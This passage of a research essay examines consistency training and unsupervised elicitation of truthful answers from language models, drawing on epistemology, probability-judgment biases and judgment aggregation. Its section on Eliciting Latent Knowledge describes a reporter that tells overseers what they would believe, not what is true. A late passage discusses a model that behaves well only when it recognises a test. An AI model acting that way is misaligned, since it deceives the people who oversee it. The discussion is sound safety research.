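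One example in the paper has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, but only four give opposite statements different labels. Of those four, the two that give the same label to the statements favouring honesty and correct code score higher on predictability. Only the model's existing sense of "harmless" then makes "true" the better label for both.

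The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on reference labels.

| Task | Reference labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
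| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The consistency rule doesn't seem to be the main reason for these strong results. Without the rule, the method almost always gave every item the same label on the third task. On the second task, this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues conclude that predictability matters most. The rule mainly blocks trivial solutions, and the model chooses among the remaining labels using what it learned from human text.

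They also built a task that the method was bound to fail. Each item was a pair of poems, and the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. Consistency could not reveal a preference the model had no reason to expect, but a few labelled pairs would probably have been enough to reveal it.

A method can also fail when the model represents the right concept but another one is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on statements from a fact-checking website that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The tests included a relative of Wen and colleagues' method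 that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

Canavan and colleagues also tried adding easy questions with known answers as anchors, such as whether one number is larger than another. Combining these with unlabelled hard questions helped only partly. One likely reason is that statements about numbers have no political leaning, so training a probe on them can't make it ignore politics. They resemble the anchors 100, 010 and 110 in the lamp example, which are all correct but give no information about the third switch. Averaging several unsupervised predictors also helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models without written reasoning, and newer reasoning models may do better.

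### What a guarantee requires

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a formal account of why such methods work and of how many anchors a guarantee takes. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, predicting each answer after seeing the earlier ones. A coherent set is one that the model could write down in few bits. Suppose someone knows the answers to N questions drawn at random from the set, and chooses the answers that best balance accuracy on those questions against coherence. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy over all the questions is then at least

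1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

G is about 2B + 1.44, where B is the number of bits the model would need to write down the correct answers. The table shows the guaranteed accuracy for δ = 0.05.

| Bits needed for the correct answers | 100 anchors | 1,000 anchors | 10,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 77% | 93% |
| 100 | No guarantee | 36% | 80% |

The formula requires fewer anchors when the correct answers are already natural for the model, but it guarantees nothing without any anchors. It describes the worst case, and real accuracy may be far higher. The anchors must also be a random sample of the questions, which is a harder requirement to meet and an impossible one if nobody can grade some of the questions.

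Researchers often maximise coherence without any new labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that this works because the model's pretraining data act as the anchors. The most coherent answers might be those of a conspiracy theory, but they argue that the model would give such answers a low probability because they contradict most of the pretraining data. They leave open whether the data are enough to single out one set of answers.

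Their own toy example also shows that the most coherent set of answers isn't always the one with the most correct answers, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. A person has a 30% chance of using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise the person uses mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations has a 17.5% chance. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, which gets 30% of answers right on average. Answering "mustard" for burgers and "ketchup" for fries gets 35% right.

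### A model that predicts what people would believe

A model trained on human text might also learn to say what people would believe instead of what is true, and this possibility is unusually hard to rule out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, described the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions about the vault, on cases where they are sure of the answers. The reporter might learn to state what the AI has worked out, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. These two reporters would give different answers if a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the people watching wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

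Asking the question in several ways doesn't help. The reporter that predicts human beliefs will answer that the diamond is there. If the question is split into parts, it will answer that the diamond was there yesterday, that nobody has entered since and that nothing has left, which together give the same answer. All the answers describe one consistent but false scene. People contradict themselves, so a reporter that copied their first reactions would fail many checks. A reporter that predicted what a careful person would conclude after some thought could pass them, and consistency training might simply turn the first kind of reporter into the second.

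Most anchors don't distinguish the two kinds of reporter either. People supply anchors for questions they are confident about, and they are usually right about those, so both kinds of reporter give the correct answer. A question can distinguish them only if people would get it wrong and someone learns the correct answer another way.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more kinds of check, though they describe this as speculation. They reason that to predict internet text, a model must represent the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people, and any of these sets of beliefs might be consistent enough to pass the checks.

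Some evidence suggests that current methods don't just recover human opinion. Wen and colleagues also tested their method on picking which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels. The method therefore wasn't just predicting those annotators' answers, but it could still have been predicting what well-informed people would conclude.

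In a 2021 online discussion, one researcher argued that enough checks could still make honesty the likely outcome. People could keep adding checks until the answers looked coherent however anyone investigated them. By then the model would be passing checks not used in training, which takes a lot of work because it has to understand what the words in the questions mean to people. Another replied that checks rule out some behaviour but still allow a range from complete honesty to answers that are coherent but often inaccurate. People may also be unable to invent enough checks on unfamiliar subjects. Someone who doesn't speak French can use grammar and related languages to test answers about a French text, but has nothing similar for the signals that neural networks might pass to each other.

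If investigating only means asking the model more questions, a reporter that predicts people's beliefs can keep passing, because it gives the answers that will look right to them. If it also includes opening the vault, people will find the photograph, but then they have an anchor. More checks make the reporter's task harder, because it has to predict the outcome of every investigation people might try. At some point, reporting what the AI has worked out may become easier to learn than predicting all those outcomes. Nobody has shown that this point exists or where it would be.

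### When agreement makes witnesses credible

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Critics reply that the events in a good novel also fit together, even though they never happened. Some philosophers have made the dispute more precise by treating beliefs as witness reports and calculating when agreement makes the reports more likely to be true.

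Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses independently name the same one. If each witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the name they agree on is right 62% of the time. If each is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the name they agree on is also right only 10% of the time. Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement helps only if the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own. A model's answers from different decompositions of a question are often not independent, because they share errors.

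Even when both conditions hold, how well the reports fit together doesn't settle which set of reports to believe. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson proved versions of the claim that no measure of coherence always ranks the more probable set higher, even with everything else equal. Their argument uses several statements, each with its own independent witness. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the statements are false. Let x be the chance that a witness affirms a false statement divided by the chance that the witness affirms a true one. For three statements, the probability that all are true, given that the witnesses affirm them, is

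a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Suppose two sets of three statements each have a 30% chance of being entirely true. Set A has a 70% chance of containing exactly two false statements. Set B has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false statement and a 50% chance of containing three.

| | Good witnesses (x = 0.2) | Poor witnesses (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A is entirely true | 91% | 40% |
| Set B is entirely true | 87% | 42% |

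Set A deserves more trust than set B if the witnesses are good, and less if they are poor. A score that ignores witness quality ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Agreement can still be evidence of how reliable the witnesses are when we don't know this beforehand, a case Bovens and Hartmann also study. Suppose a model is equally likely to be accurate or to be guessing. If it is accurate, two routes always give the same answer, and if it is guessing, they do so 10% of the time. Agreement between the routes then raises the chance that the model is accurate from 50% to 91%. If consistency training makes the routes agree 95% of the time even when the model is guessing, agreement raises that chance only to 51%. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if an inaccurate model would be unlikely to produce it.

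### Tests that separate recovery from suppression

After consistency training, an evaluator needs evidence that the training doesn't produce automatically. Three outcomes are possible, and each would lead to different results. In recovery, the answers agree because they have become correct. In local suppression, they agree only on the questions and rules used in training. In consistent error, they agree everywhere but reflect a false belief or a prediction of what people think.

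| Test | Recovery | Local suppression | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on splits not used in training | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Violations of other kinds of check | Fall | Stay the same or rise | Fall |
| Accuracy on anchored questions that people get right | Rises | Stays about the same | May rise |
| Accuracy on anchored questions that people get wrong | Rises | Stays about the same | Stays low or falls |

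The first two tests use checks or splits held out of training and repair. If the training used the direct forecast for the rail line and the split on the council vote, the evaluator could test the split on the tunnel. A split on whether the council approves the budget would be too similar to the council vote to count as held out. The evaluator could also test a different kind of check, such as training on negation and testing the rules for conditional probabilities. ArbitrageForecaster failed this kind of test when repairing negation made its conditional forecasts less consistent. Passing both tests is evidence against local suppression, but a model with a consistent error passes them as easily as a correct one.

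Telling those two apart requires measuring accuracy. In the invented example in the next table, a model answers 1,000 anchored questions both directly and through a split, before and after training.

| | Before training | After recovery | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers that are right | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Questions where the answers agree | 600 | 950 | 950 |
| Agreeing answers that are right | 480 (80%) | 780 (82%) | 570 (60%) |
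| Wrong direct answers that the check flags | 280 of 400 (70%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

An evaluator who saw only the second row couldn't tell recovery from suppression. With suppression, an answer that passes the check is less likely to be right than before training, and the check misses almost every error. Recovery also makes the check less useful, because both routes agree on most of the errors that remain after training. An evaluator who wants to keep a warning signal should therefore keep some kinds of check out of training.

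The answers that changed are the most informative. If training changes 20 anchored answers and 15 of them go from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would raise accuracy but would be no evidence of recovery.

The choice of anchors matters more than their number. Forecasts are a good source because events eventually settle them and some outcomes surprise everyone. Researchers can also create questions the evaluators get wrong by hiding part of the evidence from them, as the photograph does in the vault. If the trained model gives the answer the evaluators would have believed, it is probably predicting their judgments. Researchers have to keep the anchors out of training, including the decision about when to stop.

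Qiu and colleagues report one result that recovery would predict. They maximised the coherence of a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. But people can solve these problems, so the result doesn't rule out that the model is predicting what people would answer. A similar experiment on questions that people get wrong would be more informative, especially with a control model trained on the same questions without a reward for agreement.

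## Questions whose answer depends on how they are split

All the checks and repairs so far assume that a question has one correct answer, however it is split. Some questions may not have one. Even when a question does, people's answers can depend on the split. This affects AI systems because many of the judgments they learn from come from people. In iterated amplification, for instance, a person writes the answers the model trains on.

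### Parts that add up to more than the whole

In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a death in the United States is due to various causes. One group put natural causes at 58%. Another put cancer at 18%, heart attacks at 22% and other natural causes at 33%. These three categories cover all natural causes, so their total should be close to 58%, but it is 73%.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain results of this kind by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

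P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People generally judge an event to have more support when its description lists its parts, because they don't think of every disease when they read "natural causes". Listing the parts of an event therefore raises its judged probability, and listing the parts of the alternative lowers it.

The formula makes the probabilities of two descriptions add up to 1, but with three descriptions the total can be higher. Suppose someone is judging three possible causes of a delay to the rail line. Each cause has a support of 1, but "one of the other two causes" has a support of only 1.6 because it names neither. Each cause then gets 1/2.6, or 38%, and the three add up to 115%. An evaluator who asked only about "the tunnel" and "one of the other two causes" would find no violation, because those two answers add up to 100%. Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities,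 showed a similar pattern, with three labels that averaged 0.38 each, though the reason may be different.

A survey on diagnosis, *Medicine in words and numbers*, found the same excess. Participants read three case descriptions and judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "other". Their estimates added up to more than 100% in all three cases, whether they answered in words or numbers. The excess was larger when the form listed the other diagnoses separately.

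Splitting a question sometimes lowers the total instead of raising it. People who learn the probabilities of several separate routes to an outcome tend to judge the outcome less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* traces at least part of this drop to a small share of participants who gave very low estimates, and reports that explaining the figures reduced the drop. An evaluator therefore can't correct human estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

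In the mortality experiment, asking about the parts gave the better estimate, since about nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes. Making both groups agree on 58% would have removed the violation by discarding the more accurate answer.

### An equal share for every item on the list

Analysts often ask an expert for the probability of each event on a list, where exactly one of the events will happen. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the answers depend on the length of the list. They suggest that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. An event therefore starts at one half on a list of two and one seventh on a list of seven.

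This partition dependence appeared both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. In the five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

The wording of a question can suggest a set of possibilities without listing them. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, give the example of asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day, though the event is the same.

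In Fox and Rottenstreich's original experiments, published in 2003, 49% of people who got the second wording gave exactly the equal share for the longer list, compared with 19% of those who got the first. The effect remained when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median 40% chance of success under the two-way wording and 23% under the other. Ding and Feldman repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the effects reappeared but were weaker, and they found no consistent support for the effect on one of the questions or in an experiment where people chose between options instead of estimating probabilities.

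The size of the bias may be measurable. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, look for a way to reduce it, starting from a model that mixes a person's support for an event with an equal share. In a simple version, let b be the probability the person would give without the bias, and let w be the weight on the equal share. With K events on the list,

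judged probability = w/K + (1 − w)b

Two lists of different lengths are enough to find both w and b. If someone gives Sunday 26% under the two-way wording and 11.7% under the seven-way wording, the gap of 14.3 points must equal w × (1/2 − 1/7), so w is 0.4 and b is 10%. Averaging the two answers would discard the gap and give 19%, almost twice what the person believes.

It only works if w is the same for both lists, and w may differ. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model in which people judge a probability by combining a limited number of mental samples with a starting assumption that all the events are equally likely. That assumption has one term for each event on the list, so a longer list can give it more weight.

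All of these results are errors, because the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day doesn't depend on how someone words the question. A model that learns from such estimates may well copy this dependence on wording, and a consistency check should flag it.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from legal scholarship in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and conduct that breaches it.

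| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own views. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, but not if it votes on the verdict directly.

The conflict is even sharper in another of List and Pettit's examples, where three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the claims separately would commit the group to the sacrifice.

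Such conflicts needn't be rare. If three judges answered both legal questions by tossing coins, the two procedures would conflict in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9%. With a very large panel, the figure would approach 25%, because about a quarter of the members would say yes to both questions, almost never a majority.

If there is a fact about whether the defendant is liable, neither voting on the premises nor voting on the verdict is always more accurate. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on each premise, independently. When the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict 61% of the time, and voting on the verdict does so 49% of the time. When there was a contract but no breach, voting on the premises produces a wrong verdict of liable 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the verdict.

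### What the theorem rules out

A different voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit consider two or more people who judge a claim P, a claim Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and its denial. They assume that each person takes a side on everything, avoids contradictions and accepts whatever follows from his or her other judgments. They then ask for a rule that combines these judgments and meets three conditions:

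- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They prove that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group judgments as orderly as those of its members.

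The three judges show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because rejecting the third claim requires the court to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and it has already rejected the claim that there was a contract.

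The theorem implies that any such rule fails for some combinations of views, but not necessarily for all. List and Pettit describe four workable ways to avoid this problem, each of which requires giving something up.

| What the group gives up | How it decides | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members discuss the issue until their views line up along a single scale | They may never line up |
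| Anonymity | One person settles the matter | Other members' views may not count |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and derive everything else | They have to agree on which claims are the premises |
| Taking a side on everything | The group accepts only claims with a very large majority | Many questions stay open |

For the last option, List and Pettit show that the accepted claims can't contradict one another if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support each one, where k is the number of claims they vote on. The court votes on three claims, so each needs more than two thirds, which means all three judges. The judges aren't unanimous on any of the claims, so the court would decide nothing. A panel that voted on ten subquestions and a conclusion would need majorities of more than 90%. Requiring such large majorities is a group version of withholding an answer when the direct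 and composed answers differ.

A decomposition scheme has the same problem if it puts each subquestion to a panel and takes the majority answer. The panel is then voting on premises, and it may vote the other way on the whole question. When a correct answer exists, the mismatch still proves that at least one of the panel's answers is wrong. But it doesn't show that any member was inconsistent, so training the members to be more consistent wouldn't help. The same applies to a single model that answers several times, if an evaluator combines the most common subanswer at each step and compares the result with the most common direct answer.

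If different people answer different subquestions, the conflict may go unnoticed. The scheme would recommend the pay sacrifice without anyone asking the employees whether they wanted it.

### When the split sets the weights

Voting on the premises works only if people agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit doubt that they always will. One person may decide that the danger is serious and the device effective, and conclude that the pay sacrifice is right. Another may feel surer that the sacrifice is wrong, and conclude that the danger can't be so serious. Both reason validly from the same connections between the claims, but they start from different judgments, and anyone who splits the question has to choose which judgments to hold fixed.

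How a vague question is split can also determine what it means. Suppose someone asks whether the rail line is nearly finished. An engineer divides the question by sections of track and finds 90% of them complete, while an accountant divides it by budget and finds that 60% of the work is paid for. More information wouldn't reconcile their answers, because "nearly finished" doesn't specify a measure. The question can be answered once the person asking chooses one.

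The way a question of value is split can determine how much each consideration counts. Suppose a city compares two transit designs by scoring each out of 10 on three criteria and averaging the scores.

| | Cost | Travel time | Environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Bus | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 |

With three equally weighted criteria, the bus beats rail. A colleague thinks "environment" is too broad and divides it into noise, air quality and carbon emissions. Rail scores 8 on all three and the bus scores 4. With five criteria, rail averages 6.4 and the bus 5.2. Everyone still agrees on every score, but rail now wins because the split has raised the environment's share of the decision from one third to three fifths.

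If the city had already decided that the environment should count for one third, the second result would be a mistake, and giving noise, air quality and carbon one ninth each would correct it. If the city has no settled view about the weights, I don't think either result is a mistake.

People's choices seem to depend on how the options are grouped. Ding and Feldman cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which people selected among job applicants whom the researchers had grouped by gender, nationality or university. The grouping affected which kind of diversity people sought, and experienced recruiters showed the effect too.

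### One answer or a spread

Enforcing a single answer has practical advantages even when no answer is uniquely correct. Users can predict what the system will recommend, and nobody can get a preferred result by choosing the split. Without a single answer, a manager who wants the pay sacrifice could hold a vote on the three claims, and a rail company could ask for noise to be a separate criterion. Two residents who ask about the same designs also get the same advice, however they word the question.

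Training has to settle on some weights, but a penalty for disagreement gives no reason to prefer any of them. A model might settle on the bus because that answer was easier to reach, just as the rail forecast settled at 0.36 because of the formula and not the evidence. The city's recommendation would then rest on a value judgment that nobody deliberately made.

A system could instead report how the recommendation depends on the weights. If cost and travel time share the remaining weight equally, rail wins once the environment counts for more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the decision. The city can then see which judgment it has to make. This kind of report can be as predictable as a single recommendation, provided the system gives the same report however someone splits the question.

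Pres and colleagues allow for this approach by describing a version of the consistency objective in which the right answer can depend on a user's values. A model should give compatible answers to users with the same values. Where two groups' principles call for different answers, it shouldn't impose one group's principles on the other. They add that users should state or agree to these values and that a model shouldn't infer them from protected attributes. They also consider it a failure if the model collapses into one average policy for everyone.

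In the transit example, this would make the weights part of the question. If a resident weights the three criteria equally, the model should recommend the bus under every split. If it switches to rail when someone lists noise separately, it has made an error that consistency training could reasonably target.

In an appendix, Pres and colleagues raise a further problem about who decides what counts as consistent. If the training signal comes from human feedback, it has the known faults of that feedback, such as leading models to exploit the reward or comply only strategically. They think the risk may be greater when people judge consistency from written explanations, because plausible explanations can sway them. They therefore recommend using human feedback sparingly. Value questions seem especially vulnerable, since a fluent explanation can make almost any two recommendations look compatible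 and no later event will show that the explanation was wrong.

The same appendix explains the worry that consistency training could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself. One general account of what it is and what it tends to do is easier to learn than separate rules for behaving in each context and for describing that behaviour. The model could then behave well only when it recognises a test. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations.

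That reply supports consistency between a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour, but it isn't a reason to make the model take one side on every question of value. If the model's recommendation depends on how a question is split, a faithful account of its behaviour would have to include that fact.

A reported spread depends on which splits someone tries, so an interested party could widen it with an unusual split or narrow it by leaving one out. Asking people for a range instead of a single number doesn't stop the answer from depending on the split. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how many events they were considering.

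A spread can also make an error look like a difference of opinion. The figures of 58% and 73% for natural causes of death don't represent two reasonable views. To tell an error from a difference of opinion, an evaluator can ask whether the disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on the correct subanswers. For the rail forecast it would disappear, because correct probabilities give the same figure whether the forecast is split by the council vote or by the tunnel. The disagreement over the transit designs would remain, because everyone already agrees on the scores.
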